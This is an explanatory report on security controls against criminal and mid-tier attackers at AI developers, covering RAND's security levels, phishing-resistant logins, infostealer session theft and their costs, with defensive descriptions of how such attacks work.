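# Security controls that stop criminal and mid-tier attackers, what they cost, and how AI developers measure up

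## Attackers, security levels and the terms used here

Information security at an AI developer means keeping unauthorised people away from the company's systems and data. The most valuable thing to protect is usually the model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without its developer's safeguards. Some potential attackers work for the intelligence services of powerful states, but most intruders are criminals, organised groups or the company's own staff. They rely on stolen logins, unpatched software, careless vendors and access that the company failed to remove. Known controls stop much of this, but it is harder to determine how well each one works, what it costs and how widely AI developers have adopted it.

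### One ordinary intrusion

Mandiant's *Guidance from the Frontlines* (2026), a briefing from Google's incident-response firm, describes campaigns in early 2026 by criminals using the name ShinyHunters. In a typical case, a caller directs an employee to a login page that carries the employer's branding, and the employee types in a password. Many companies also use multifactor authentication (MFA), which requires something beyond a password to log in, such as a code, a phone prompt or a hardware key. The callers get around this by enrolling their own device in the victim's MFA system so that they can answer the prompts themselves.

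They have stolen a single sign-on (SSO) login, which opens many of an organisation's applications. Google Cloud traced how a criminal group it tracks as UNC6671 uses such a login. The intruders move from a victim's account with Microsoft 365 or the SSO provider Okta to the file stores SharePoint and OneDrive, and to connected services such as Zendesk and Salesforce. In several cases they typed "confidential" and "SSN" (Social Security number) into the company's internal search. They then switched from browsing by hand to copying the data out with a program.

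Most of the field's terms relate to one of those steps. Phishing-resistant authentication would have defeated the fake login page because its cryptographic proof works only for the genuine site. An intruder can also skip the phone call and use an infostealer, malware that copies saved passwords, session tokens and keys from a device and sends them to a criminal. A session token is the data a browser or program keeps after login so that the user doesn't have to log in again, and a thief who has one may be able to use the account without logging in. A service credential is a key or token that software uses to log in to other software. Developers often leave these credentials in code, where an intruder can find them.

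Least privilege is the rule that each person or program gets only the access its task needs, which limits what an attacker can do with a stolen login. Two-party authorization requires a second person to approve a sensitive action, so an attacker with one hijacked account cannot carry it out alone. An egress limit restricts where data leaving a network can go, or how fast it can leave, and so can block or slow the copying of stolen data. An insider already has a login. The term covers employees and contractors who misuse their legitimate access, and those whom someone else bribes, coerces or impersonates.

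Exploited software flaws have overtaken stolen logins as the most common first step in a breach, according to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026). This is a first in the 19-year history of Verizon's annual breach report, whose latest edition covers incidents from November 2024 to October 2025. Part of the change comes from how Verizon classifies breaches. It added a category for pretexting, the use of a made-up story to get a victim to cooperate, which absorbed some cases previously counted as credential abuse. Descope, a vendor of login software, cites Verizon's figure that 16% of breaches would have begun with credential abuse under the old method, still only half the share for software flaws. Intruders who get in through a flaw often still need somebody's login to go further, and credential abuse occurred at some stage in 39% of breaches, more than any other technique.

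### What a thief gains from the weights

The vocabulary for weight theft comes largely from a 2024 report by RAND, an American non-profit research organisation. RAND argues for concentrating on the weights because running a stolen model costs far less than building a comparable one. Building one from scratch takes computing power, training data and algorithmic tricks. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both now old models. A thief who has the weights needs only the model's architecture (the structure the weights fit into) and enough computing power to run it. The thief might be able to infer the architecture from the weights, and RAND put the cost of running the model at under half a cent per thousand tokens (word fragments).

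*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND follow-up (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), contrasts stolen weights with stolen research ideas. A stolen training method is valuable only to a group with the chips, data and engineers to apply it, whereas someone who steals a weight file can immediately run the model or train it further without doing any research of their own.

A developer would also find it harder to monitor the use and misuse of a stolen model. NTIA, the US government's telecommunications and information agency, made the same point about models with openly available weights, which users can run on their own machines instead of going through the developer's interface. Nor can anyone recall a stolen file. RAND counts at least one of the most capable models of its time, and arguably two, as having leaked irreversibly by 2024. It cites a Meta language model in 2023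 and a model from the French company Mistral in early 2024.

The size of a frontier model's weights helps the defender. The weights of such a model (one at or near the limit of current capability) run to terabytes, and RAND expected them to grow. Moving that much data takes time and creates unusual traffic, so a company has a chance to notice or block it, whereas an engineer can simply memorise an architecture. Size doesn't guarantee protection, since a thief may settle for a compressed copy that works nearly as well. It also helps the defender that the weights sit in a definite set of files, which most people who use the model never need to read directly.

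### RAND's attackers and levels

RAND built its framework from written sources and interviews with 32 experts (its concluding chapter says 31). Fourteen of them worked at frontier AI companies, eight in security and six in other senior roles. The rest were government security specialists, security-industry figures, independent AI experts and two specialists in insider threats. From this material RAND compiled 38 attack vectors, or distinct ways of getting closer to the weights, in nine categories:

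- running unauthorised code
- compromising existing credentials
- undermining the access control system
- bypassing the main security system altogether
- attacks specific to AI, such as malicious code in machine-learning software
- difficult access to data or networks, such as wiretaps
- unauthorised physical access
- supply chain attacks, through a company's suppliers
- human intelligence, which covers bribery, extortion and planted job candidates

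RAND listed an attack vector if it found a real case in which the vector had succeeded. If it found none, it listed the vector only if several experts vouched for cases that aren't publicly known, or if most of the experts who commented thought the vector was new but likely.

RAND then sorted attackers into five categories of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, each of which includes the abilities of those below it. The experts scored each category's chance of success with each vector from 1 to 5, where 1 means up to 20% and 5 means more than 80%. The last column below counts the vectors that score above 1 in the capability table of RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights*.

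| Category | Roughly comparable to | Budget, up to | Typical actors | Vectors scoring above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited expertise, several days | $1,000 | Hobbyists, wholly untargeted attacks | 10 |
| OC2 | One capable professional, several weeks | $10,000 | Individual professional hackers, groups on low-priority jobs | 15 |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months; also insiders | $1 million | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | 29 |
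| OC4 | 100 people with varied skills, a year, state resources | $10 million | Leading state-sponsored groups | 37 |
| OC5 | 1,000 people years ahead of public knowledge, several years | $1 billion | The few top-priority operations of the most capable states | 38 |

The largest increase is from OC2 to OC3, where the number of workable vectors almost doubles. The scores for bribery and extortion rise from 1 to 4, and the score for finding and using a zero-day, a software flaw that the vendor does not yet know about, rises from 2 to 4. Even an amateur scores 3, a 40–60% chance of success, for tricking staff and for attacking software that the victim has failed to update.

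RAND's experts based those percentages on a victim with only the weakest of the five levels of protection, an average technology company with standard defences. They counted any advance towards the weights as a success, while a complete theft usually combines several vectors. For both reasons, the scores overstate the risk to a well-defended developer. However, each score describes a single operation, and RAND points out that repeated attempts raise the chance that one succeeds, so even an attack with a score of 1 can eventually work. Ten independent attempts with a 10% chance each would produce at least one success about 65% of the time.

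A commodity attacker (roughly OC1 and OC2) is a criminal or hobbyist who uses widely sold tools and stolen data against many targets at once. A mid-tier attacker (OC3) is an organised crime group, industrial spy or insider able to run a targeted operation without a leading state's resources.

The security levels, SL1 to SL5, correspond to the attacker categories, OC1 to OC5. A system is at SL1 if it can likely thwart OC1, at SL2 if it can likely thwart most OC2 efforts, and so on. RAND defines SL5 more weakly, as a system that "could plausibly be claimed" to thwart most OC5 operations. For each level, RAND also wrote a benchmark, which lists the measures it estimates are the minimum. Each list includes the measures from the levels below it. In general, a measure against a particular vector goes into the lowest level whose matching attacker scores above 1 for that vector.

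| | SL1 | SL2 | SL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logins | Ordinary MFA, usually a password plus a text message or app | Hardware keys for access to the weights and related code | As SL2, with permissions that expire |
| Software updates | Two weeks on company devices, a month in hard cases | 7 days on personal devices, 21 on production systems | For critical fixes, 2 days and 7 days |
| Weights | Encryption and an access log | Storage on servers only, with checks on all copies | A few central stores; staff use interfaces that make copying hard |
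| Vendors | A look at the software's reputation | Security review of every new vendor | Security equal to the developer's own for any vendor within reach of sensitive material |
| Testing | Yearly internal review | Break-in test by an accredited outside firm | Continuous break-in tests, plus an elite outside team |
| Insiders | Not covered | Not covered | Background checks, an insider-threat programme, two-party authorization for sensitive code |

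Insiders, in the bottom row, are first covered at SL3, together with crime syndicates. A company can therefore meet every item of SL2 and have no particular defence against its own staff, though RAND calls insiders one of the biggest risks for a system at that level.

This report uses SL2 as the standard for stopping commodity attackers and SL3 for mid-tier ones. Above SL3, RAND no longer trusts software assurances or general-purpose hardware at the most critical points, asks for four independent layers of security instead of two, and expects real losses in productivity. In 2024, it judged that SL5 was not yet achievable.

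### How much weight the benchmarks can bear

RAND rightly cautions that its benchmarks are "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime". It based them on the considered opinions of informed people, gathered through rounds of consultation, and not on trials in which attackers of known ability attacked systems at a known security level. Most experts commented on only a minority of the vectors, and the scores are a "center of mass" of their views rather than an average. The experts from AI companies knew the systems first-hand, but their employers would have to pay to meet the benchmarks.

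The experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 and on what the less capable attackers can do, which are the points that matter most here. They differed over the details of SL3, which some wanted slightly stricter and others slightly looser. They agreed much less about which measures contribute most to security. The lists therefore give no reliable way to judge a company that has implemented two-thirds of SL2, because nobody has established which measures are most harmful to leave out.

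OC3 is an awkward category because it includes both a ten-person criminal group with a million dollars and a single resentful researcher with little money, perhaps no hacking skill, and a valid login. RAND groups them because a robust defence against either costs about the same, although the measures only partly overlap. Each vector's score reflects the OC3 actor who is best at it. The column therefore describes a composite attacker with a syndicate's ability to find zero-days and an employee's access to the building, which few real attackers will match. The SL3 benchmark likewise combines the measures against all OC3 actors. A developer could be strong against outside criminals but weak against insiders, and the single label SL3 would not show this.

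The scores also date from 2024. RAND marked several vectors, including social engineering, as liable to change very quickly. IFP's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, an essay by the RAND study's lead author, predicts that AI models will make attackers with few resources increasingly capable.

### Whether partial protection is worth having

The case for reaching SL3, even if a leading state could still steal the weights, is that far fewer attackers could. An OC3 operation takes ten skilled people and a million dollars, or one employee of the developer. OC4 takes a hundred people and the backing of a state, and RAND reserves OC5 for a handful of operations. Each capable attacker adds another chance of theft, so stopping the most numerous kinds of attacker should lower the total risk. It probably also changes who ends up with the model, because a state that steals weights has reasons to keep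 quiet about it, while a criminal may sell them to several buyers or post them online.

The obvious objection is that one theft may be enough. Nobody can take back a copied file, and if a model is dangerous in the hands of any hostile party, it helps little that only one of them has it. Hardening against criminals may not even add much to the effort a state needs. RAND notes that states with established hacking programmes spend little extra on each further operation because they have already paid for the tools.

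An example with invented numbers shows where the two sides disagree. Suppose twenty criminal groups each have an independent 5% chance of stealing the weights in a year, and one state has a 50% chance. The probability of at least one theft is about 82%, and stopping all the criminals lowers it to 50%. If the state's chance is 95% instead, stopping the criminals lowers the probability only from about 98% to 95%, which is almost no gain for anyone who cares only about whether a theft happens. But the expected number of successful thieves still drops by one, from 1.95 to 0.95. The value of partial protection therefore depends on how likely the best attacker is to succeed, and on whether the harm grows with the number and kind of people who hold the model. SL3 is very valuable for a model that would mostly help fraudsters and small criminal groups, and much less so for one that could shift the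 balance of power between states.

Even in that worst case, the objection supports going beyond SL3 rather than skipping it, because the higher benchmarks include all of the lower ones. Attackers of any level could get into a system that resists exotic state techniques but can be breached with a phone call. RAND generally advises developers to get one level working properly before spending heavily on the next, but says those who must climb several levels within a few years should start early on whatever takes longest to build.

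## Logins that cannot be phished

Intruders who use a phone call to get past ordinary MFA usually send the victim to a fake login page, and they can rent the software that runs it. *Unmasking Organizations' Security Postures*, an Okta study (Liu, 2025), reports that one such kit, EvilProxy, costs about $400 a month. Phishing-resistant authentication defeats these kits by design. There is good evidence that it also defeats them in practice, though less than the headline figures suggest. Much of the remaining risk comes from the weaker logins and recovery procedures that companies keep alongside it.

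### How a fake site gets past codes and prompts

In relay phishing, also known as adversary-in-the-middle phishing, the attacker puts a copy of the company's login page at a similar address. An employee types a username and password there, and the attacker immediately enters them at the genuine site, which asks for the second factor. If the second factor is a code from a text message or an authenticator app, the fake page asks the employee for it and the attacker enters it at the genuine site before it expires. If it is a prompt on the employee's phone, the attacker doesn't need to relay anything, because the employee is expecting the prompt and taps "Yes". The genuine site then issues a session token to the attacker, who submitted the login.

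Some attackers relay stolen logins to the genuine site by hand. Cloudflare (2022), an internet infrastructure company, analysed a fake page that sent each password to the attacker through the messaging app Telegram and then asked the victim for a code. Kits like EvilProxy automate the relay by passing the employee's input to the genuine site and the site's replies back to the employee. According to Okta's *Threat actors*, the attacker can set such a page to capture the session token as it passes through. The employee may end up in the real application and notice nothing wrong.

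### Where the relay fails

FIDO2 is a login standard from the FIDO Alliance, an industry group, and WebAuthn is the part of it that websites use. It replaces the code with a digital signature. A login works like this:

1. The employee registers once, on the genuine site. An authenticator, which is either a small hardware key or a chip in a laptop or phone, creates a pair of matching cryptographic keys for that site. The site stores the public key and the authenticator keeps the private key.
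2. At each later login, the site sends the browser a challenge, a fresh random value.
3. The browser gives the authenticator the challenge, together with the address of the site it actually has open.
4. The employee touches the authenticator or unlocks it with a PIN or fingerprint. The authenticator uses the private key to sign a message that covers the challenge and the address.
5. The site checks the signature against the public key. It lets the employee in only if the challenge and the address are both right.

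A relay fails at step 3. The attacker can fetch a real challenge from the genuine site and pass it to the employee's browser, but the browser reports the address of the fake site it has open. The authenticator then either finds no private key for that address or signs a message that the genuine site rejects. The attacker can't correct the address, because any change invalidates the signature. The login fails even if the employee trusts the page and types in the password.

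Ulqinaku, Assal and colleagues (2021) point out in *Is Real-time Phishing Eliminated with FIDO?* that all this assumes the attacker doesn't control the browser. FIDO2 also doesn't stop an infostealer from taking the session token after a genuine login.

### Hardware keys and passkeys

The main practical choice with a FIDO2 credential, also known as a passkey, is where to keep its private key. One option is a hardware key, a separate device that usually plugs into a USB port and works with any compatible computer. A thief may also need the device's PIN. The model tested at a German company wipes itself after eight wrong PIN attempts (Lassak, Lindemann and Kowalewski, 2025, *From TOTPs to Security Keys*).

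A device-bound passkey stays in the security chip of a single laptop or phone. The employee has nothing extra to carry, but must enrol again on each new device. With a synced passkey, a cloud account copies the private key to the user's other devices, so losing a phone is much less of a problem.

All three defeat a relay because they use the same address check. But attackers can also target a synced passkey through the cloud account that syncs it. Okta's *Keeping Phishing Adversaries Out of the Middle* warns that companies using passkeys must accept the risk of a compromised personal cloud account. Okta sells a rival product, FastPass, which binds credentials to one device, but the warning is sound for synced passkeys. RAND's SL2 benchmark requires hardware keys for access to the weights and related code, so a synced passkey would not meet the benchmark for that access.

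### What the studies measured

Google's data allow the most detailed comparison of methods. Doerfler, Marincenko and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating Login Challenges as a Defense Against Account Takeover*, looked back at attempts to hijack Google accounts between February and May 2018. They counted how often the hijacker failed a login challenge, which is a request for further proof of identity when a login looks suspicious. The sample contained 300,000 challenges to automated bots, 50,867 to phishers and 453 to targeted attackers, who were after 214 particular accounts. The table gives the share of attempts stopped, with 95% error margins in percentage points.

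| Proof requested | Automated bots | Bulk phishing | Targeted attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text-message code | 100% (±1) | 96% (±1) | 76% (±6) |
| Authenticator-app code | 100% (±3) | 94% (±7) | Too few cases |
| Phone prompt | 100% (±1) | 99% (±1) | 90% (±9) |
| Security key | 100% (±25) | 100% (±28) | 2 of 2 attempts |

Security keys stopped every attack in the study, but there were very few cases. The wide margins of error on those results correspond to samples of roughly fifteen bot attempts and a dozen phishing attempts. The study is therefore weak evidence about keys, though it is strong evidence about text codes and prompts. Google's public summary, *New research* (Thomas and Moscicki, 2019), accurately reports that no user who relied exclusively on security keys fell victim to targeted phishing, but it omits how few such cases there were.

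Prompts did better than text codes, and Doerfler and colleagues offer two likely reasons. A prompt shows the device and location of whoever is trying to log in, so the victim can refuse. A text code can also stay valid for hours or days, whereas an app code changes every 30 to 60 seconds.

The 96% figure for text codes is probably too high now. The study counted an attacker as stopped if they gave up or asked for a different challenge, so the figure largely reflects how few bulk phishers in 2018 managed to relay a code, not how well text codes resist relay attacks. Rented kits should have increased the number of phishers who can relay codes. Even in 2018, text-code challenges failed to stop targeted attackers about a quarter of the time, and hack-for-hire groups charged only about $750 to break into an account.

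Meyer, Romero and colleagues at Microsoft studied business accounts on the company's Azure login service that had shown suspicious activity. In *How effective is multifactor authentication at deterring cyberattacks?*, they estimated that MFA cut the risk of compromise by 99.22% overall, and by 98.56% where credentials had leaked.

Their other headline figure is that more than 99.99% of accounts with MFA stayed secure, but if both results describe the same population, so did about 99% of accounts without it. The estimates also combine all the kinds of attack that hit those accounts. They are a good argument for having some MFA, but a poor guide to what happens when a capable group targets one AI developer and runs a relay against its staff. Accounts with MFA may also belong to more careful organisations, which would exaggerate the effect of MFA.

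The largest trial of keys specifically is at Google, which told the security news site KrebsOnSecurity (2018) that none of its more than 85,000 employees had lost a work account to phishing since it began requiring keys in early 2017. That covers about a year and a half at a company that attracts many attackers. But Google reported the result itself, there was no control group, and the company had many other defences. I would give the result more weight if Google had also said how many accounts it was losing before it required keys.

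Liu's study uses the address check to detect relay pages. When an employee with a phishing-resistant login lands on one, the authenticator blocks the login and Okta's log records the false address. Over 26 months and about 3 billion phishing-resistant sign-ins at thousands of organisations, Liu found about 44,000 blocked logins, most of them harmless mismatches. They involved 512 addresses, of which 190 were malicious, and users engaged with those 190 a total of 369 times. Counting EvilProxy pages alone, at least 0.12% of organisations had an employee engage with a relay page in a given month. In five of seven EvilProxy incidents, the customer's administrators did not notice anything until Okta told them.

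These numbers measure how often people reach the fake page. A successful attack would not appear among the refusals, so the numbers can't measure how often a phishing-resistant login fails. The sample also over-represents organisations with mature security, and Liu treats the 0.12% as a lower bound.

Okta also reported that, in eight months of customer data from 2023, organisations with more phishing-resistant logins had far fewer credential and fraud attacks. This is only a correlation, and the attacks counted were detected attempts, such as password guessing and fraudulent text-message traffic, rather than break-ins. The use of phishing-resistant methods grew by 63% in a year, according to Okta's *The Secure Sign-in Trends Report 2025* (2025), but Liu puts adoption at only 14%, compared with 70% for MFA of any kind.

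### Twilio and Cloudflare

In the summer of 2022, criminals texted the staff of many companies, including Cloudflare, with links to fake Okta login pages. On 20 July, at least 76 Cloudflare employees received the messages in less than a minute. The attackers had registered the address cloudflare-okta.com under 40 minutes earlier, too recently for Cloudflare's monitoring to detect it. Three employees entered their passwords, and KrebsOnSecurity (2022) reported that intercepted credentials also showed at least three had done so. The attackers tried the passwords on the real login page but couldn't log in, because Cloudflare requires a hardware key for every application and doesn't use one-time codes.

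Twilio, which sends text messages and login codes for other companies, did worse. According to Twilio's *Incident Report* (2022), some employees entered their credentials on similar pages, and the attackers used them to reach internal administrative tools. The intrusion affected 209 customers and 93 users of Authy, Twilio's authenticator app, and the attackers registered their own devices on those users' accounts. Okta, which relied on Twilio to deliver some of its login codes, moved that traffic to another provider, according to Okta's *Detecting Scatter Swine*. Twilio later gave FIDO2 keys to all its employees.

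Two companies are too few to establish a success rate, and these two differed in more than their keys. Cloudflare's staff began reporting the messages within about a minute. Two minutes later, its security team confirmed that the fake site was blocked on company devices, and its software would have stopped the remote-access program that the page tried to install. Cloudflare also sells several of the products it credits. Twilio says the wider campaign harvested one-time passwords, but does not specify which second factor its own staff were using.

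Cloudflare's logs are better evidence than the comparison with Twilio, because they record login attempts that had the correct password and were blocked by the key. A fast response alone would probably not have stopped the attackers, since Cloudflare reset the three passwords about 47 minutes after the first reports and a relay attack takes only seconds.

### Ways around the key

An attacker who can't relay a signature can try to steer the victim to a weaker login method. Ulqinaku and colleagues built a downgrade attack of this kind against Google's login. Their fake page asks for the security key and ignores the response. Meanwhile, the attacker selects another method on the real site, and the fake page then asks for a code from an authenticator app.

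The researchers asked 51 people in Ottawa and Zürich to play a new employee with a security key and work through 15 emails, four of which were phishing. Twenty-eight participants (55%) submitted their credentials without showing any awareness of the attack. Another 18 (35%) were potentially susceptible, and only five (10%) noticed and held back. The key played no part in any of those five cases. Some participants took the request for a code as a sign of extra security. The accounts were not their own and many had little experience with keys, so the study does not predict the rate in a real company, but it does show that owning a key offers little protection if the site also accepts another login method.

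Of the top 100 websites, 23 supported FIDO at the time, and all 23 also allowed weaker methods. Consumer sites do this because requiring security keys will lock some customers out. In Google's 2018 data, legitimate users with two-step login completed 67% of security-key challenges and 82% of text-code challenges.

Employers can fix this by switching off the weaker login methods. According to Okta, once administrators enforce phishing resistance in policy, attackers can't trick users into selecting another method. Okta has seen attackers try to persuade privileged users to unplug their security keys, hoping the login would fall back to a weaker method. Winterford (2023), in *An Unexpected Endorsement for WebAuthn*, argues that companies must enforce the use of strong authenticators, because merely offering them leaves the weaker methods available to attackers.

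Losing a key is a bigger problem when keys are mandatory. If an employee can get back in through a link sent to a personal email address, the account is only as secure as that mailbox. Ulqinaku and colleagues therefore recommend that every alternative login and recovery method resist the same attacks as the key. Google's Advanced Protection Program, an optional scheme for people at high risk, requires two keys and warns that recovery may take a few days if both are missing. Because a company knows its staff, it can improve on this by registering two authenticators for each person and replacing lost ones face to face. However, Lassak and colleagues cite an earlier study of 118 professionals that found no standardised recovery process.

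Callers can also bypass the employee and target the help desk. The FIDO Alliance relayed a warning from Okta about callers who tried to get IT service desks at US companies to reset MFA for highly privileged users. Okta advised enforcing phishing-resistant login on administrator accounts. That helps, but a help-desk worker who can remove one key and enrol another can undo the protection in a single call. The vendor Obsidian Security found that intruders in the ShinyHunters-style attacks of 2026 also used changes to MFA settings to keep their access to a hijacked account.

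The remedy has to cover enrolment as well as login. Adding an authenticator should require an existing phishing-resistant one. If someone has lost all of theirs, the help desk can call the number in their personnel file or ask them to appear with identification. Two people should approve any reset for accounts that can reach the weights. These rules follow from how the attack works, but none of the studies above tested them.

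### What it costs

A basic hardware key cost $20 in 2018, according to KrebsOnSecurity, and about the same in 2021, according to Ulqinaku and colleagues. At that price, a main key and a spare cost $40 per employee, or $40,000 for a company of 1,000. Keys that enforce stronger PINs often cost more.

Staff time may well cost more than the hardware. If enrolment takes half an hour and an employee's time costs $100 an hour, that adds $50 per person. If one employee in ten needs a replacement each year, and each case takes an hour of staff time plus a new $20 key, replacements add $12 per employee per year. These time and loss rates are illustrative assumptions.

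Lassak and colleagues followed 34 employees of a medium-sized German IT company in spring 2024 as they logged in with passwords and app codes for one week, then with keys for four weeks. The average login took 21.6 seconds with a password and code, 19.6 with a key and PIN, and 16.5 with a key and fingerprint, though the differences were not statistically significant. The share of satisfied users rose from 21% with passwords and codes to 59% with a key and PIN and 70% with a key and fingerprint.

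Participants had more mundane problems with the security key. Ten worried about carrying it between home and office, and one who forgot it could not reach the company intranet. Six were short of USB ports, and eight had difficulty with the fingerprint reader. Some people who normally used a fingerprint forgot their PIN, and the company had to reset their keys and help them recover their accounts. Eight participants did not believe that the key resisted phishing, so companies also need to explain what it is for when they enrol staff.

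The cost of protecting older and unconnected applications is harder to estimate. At the German company, services outside the SSO system did not support FIDO2, so employees kept using passwords and codes for them. Six participants preferred their keys but wanted to give them up after the study to have one consistent way of logging in. Only a small part of the unconnected services was truly outdated software, and the company could have integrated many of the others. Cloudflare solved the problem by putting its own access gateway in front of every application, including legacy ones, and requiring a hardware key there. The cost of doing the same depends on how many applications a company has and how old they are. Any application left outside remains open to relay phishing, so a developer with limited time should start with the applications that give access to the weights, the source code and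 the administrator accounts.

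## Infostealer malware and stolen session tokens

A hardware key protects the login, but not the session token that the employee's browser stores afterwards. Malware on the computer can copy the token, and anyone who gets the copy can continue the session from another device. A company can keep such malware off its computers, shorten the life of each token or tie the token to one device. These measures help a lot against criminals who buy stolen tokens in bulk, but much less against someone whose malware is still running on the device.

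### From a pirated game to a cloud account

An infection usually starts when someone downloads and runs a malicious program. Bilodeau and Bergeron (2026), in *Infostealers Doesn’t Discriminate*, studied a random sample of 10,198 logs from 2025, each containing the data an infostealer took from one machine. They attributed 28% of infections to games and other entertainment, often cheats, and 27% to pirated software. These percentages are estimates because they inferred how each infection happened, partly with a language model. Their employer, Flare, sells monitoring of stolen data.

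Developers, engineers and IT staff were the most common victims in the sample. In a newer trick called ClickFix, the victim only has to paste a command into the computer's command line. Developers install tools this way all the time, so the request doesn't look strange to them. Hackread's *Fake Anthropic Sites Deliver Fileless Infostealer to Claude Code Users* describes copies of Anthropic's website that target people installing its coding tool for the first time. ThaiCERT's *Hackers Abuse Google Ads and Claude.ai Chat Feature to Trick macOS Users* warns of a similar scheme on Macs.

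The malware needs no administrator rights and can finish in a single run. It copies saved passwords, browsing history and cookies (the small files where browsers keep session tokens) from every browser profile on the machine. Okta examined one log from a computer infected by a doctored copy of the game *Hearts of Iron IV*. The stolen data included a ChatGPT session from the computer's third Chrome profile. Google began encrypting this browser data more strongly in 2024, but infostealer developers quickly found ways around the new encryption.

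The thief then sells the log on a criminal forum or through Telegram. Buyers use software to search large collections of logs for accounts with a particular service. Kirk (2026), in *Inside the underground market for AI access*, found vendors offering "checkers" that test whether a stolen session still works. To use a stolen session, the buyer loads its token into an "anti-detect" browser, which can imitate the victim's device, and routes the traffic through a proxy so that it seems to come from a plausible location. The site then treats the buyer as the logged-in employee.

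A token for the company's SSO service may also open the cloud account where the company runs its servers. How far the buyer gets depends on the employee's permissions. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a criminal, probably a ShinyHunters affiliate, who went from one stolen developer token to full control of a victim's cloud environment in about three hours. Anthropic doesn't say that an infostealer supplied that token, but the speed matters for any defence that relies on detecting the intruder.

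### Why MFA and a new password don't end the intrusion

An attacker who presents a valid session token never reaches the MFA step. Changing the password may not lock the attacker out, because some services leave existing sessions open. If the malware is still on the computer, it can also copy the new password and the next session token. SOCRadar's *Anthropic Links Claude Session Theft to Infostealer Malware* (2026) therefore advises victims to isolate and clean the device first, then end all sessions, and change passwords and keys from a different, clean device.

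In August 2026, Anthropic emailed some Claude users to tell them that infostealers had stolen their login sessions (Zorz, 2026, *Anthropic locks out Claude users after infostealers hijack login sessions*). The company had signed them out, removed their saved payment cards and begun refunding unauthorised charges. The malware included common Windows infostealers such as Vidar and Lumma, and Atomic Stealer on a small number of Macs. One victim traced the infection to a pirated game.

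Anthropic's notice, quoted at length in *Infostealers Are Hijacking Claude Sessions and Draining Subscriptions* (Paganini, 2026), warned that a computer might have been infected "for some time". Someone had only just started picking the Claude sessions out of a larger set of stolen data. Anthropic also warned that signing a user out does not remove the malware, and told victims to clean their computers first.

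SOCRadar saw no sign of a flaw or breach in Anthropic's own systems. The thieves reached customers' accounts, and perhaps the conversations and uploaded files in them, but this did not help them reach the model weights. The same malware on an Anthropic employee's computer could have stolen a session token for the company's internal systems.

### How much is stolen

The best public figures come from companies that sell protection against stolen logins and have an interest in making the problem look large. These companies also count different things.

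Flare's *2026 State of Enterprise Infostealer Identity Exposure* (2026) covers 18.7 million logs from January to November 2025. Flare searched them for saved logins to 16 corporate identity services, such as Microsoft Entra ID and Okta, and found at least one in 2.05 million logs, or 11%. To keep the count conservative, it counted only Microsoft login addresses with markers of a business account, and it left out Google Workspace because it couldn't separate business users from consumers. About 1.17 million of the logs also contained session cookies for corporate identity services, though Flare considers its cookie counts less reliable.

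Flare could not tell how many of these logins or sessions still worked, or how many logs were duplicates. The 2.05 million figure therefore counts logs containing a corporate login, and the number of companies a buyer could have entered is unknown.

The share of logs with a corporate login rose from about 6% in January 2024 to nearly 14% in November 2025. Flare suggests this is because more companies now use central login services. It also reports that total logs fell by 20% from 2024 to 2025, but its 2025 data stop in November. If the 2024 total covers all twelve months, the monthly average fell by closer to 14%. I would not put much weight on Flare's most alarming forecast, that one infection in five could expose a corporate login by the third quarter of 2026, because it relies on a jump in the first 17 days of December.

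Flashpoint, another monitoring vendor, gathers its data from criminal markets and Telegram channels. Its *Global Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) counts 7.4 million infected devices in the first half of 2026, up 27% on the previous period. Flashpoint's and Flare's figures are not directly comparable, but both suggest that infostealers infect millions of devices a year.

Okta's study is much smaller but includes expiry dates, which are more useful for judging the danger. Okta analysed logs that a vendor released free on Telegram on 2 August 2026, covering 5,871 infected machines in 162 countries. It searched the logs for session cookies from AI services and from large companies that offer AI among other things. The table shows how many of these cookies had not expired on the release date.

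| Service | Session cookies found | Not yet expired | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 9,829 | 9,213 | 94% |
| Amazon | 349 | 254 | 73% |
| Microsoft | 2,491 | 1,763 | 71% |
| Cursor | 32 | 16 | 50% |
| Anthropic | 561 | 164 | 29% |

Okta separately counted 1,843 unexpired tokens in two other formats, JSON web tokens and their encrypted variant. OpenAI had issued most of the encrypted ones that Okta found. Services may have cancelled some tokens before they expired, so these figures are upper limits on what a buyer could use from this dump. Okta also says most of the infected machines held AI-related session tokens, but this depends on counting every Google login as AI-related. Anthropic's tokens were on 404 of the machines, about 7%.

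The differences between services probably reflect how long each one lets a session last. They could also reflect when the machines were infected, since a token in an old log has had more time to expire.

### What access costs a buyer

Infostealers rent for as little as about $300 a month, according to Bilodeau and Bergeron, well within the $1,000 budget of RAND's least capable attackers. Attackers who buy logs don't need malware, and vendors give some logs away to attract subscribers, as they did with the dump Okta studied.

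Kirk found resellers offering access to AI services at 70% to 90% below the normal subscription price. Some use hijacked accounts and others exploit free trials. Victims can lose far more than the sale price. One software architect received a bill for $25,000, and an organisation received one for nearly $1 million. Thieves can also use a hijacked Claude account to buy gift subscriptions with the victim's saved card, according to Tom's Guide's *Urgent Claude AI warning*.

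These prices are for using a model. No comparable public price exists for a session inside an AI developer, which would be worth far more to a buyer who wanted the weights. But the seller may not realise what is in the log, so an employee's session could sit in a cheap or free bundle until somebody searches it for the company's name.

### Snowflake and CircleCI

Snowflake stores and analyses data for other companies. In 2024, a criminal group logged in to the accounts of about 165 of its customers, including Santander and Ticketmaster, according to Computer Weekly's *More than 160 Snowflake customers hit in targeted data theft spree* and The Stack's *Mandiant confirms 165 Snowflake breach victims*. Mandiant's investigators found that at least 79.7% of the accounts the group used had appeared in earlier leaks. One of the passwords came from an infostealer infection in November 2020. SecurityWeek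 reported that some of the infected computers were contractors' machines that were also used for personal purposes.

The group used stolen passwords, and the accounts it entered had neither MFA nor a list of permitted network addresses. MFA would probably have stopped most of these logins, and changing the passwords after the original infections would have made the old logs useless. Short sessions would not have helped, because the group could log in again with the same passwords.

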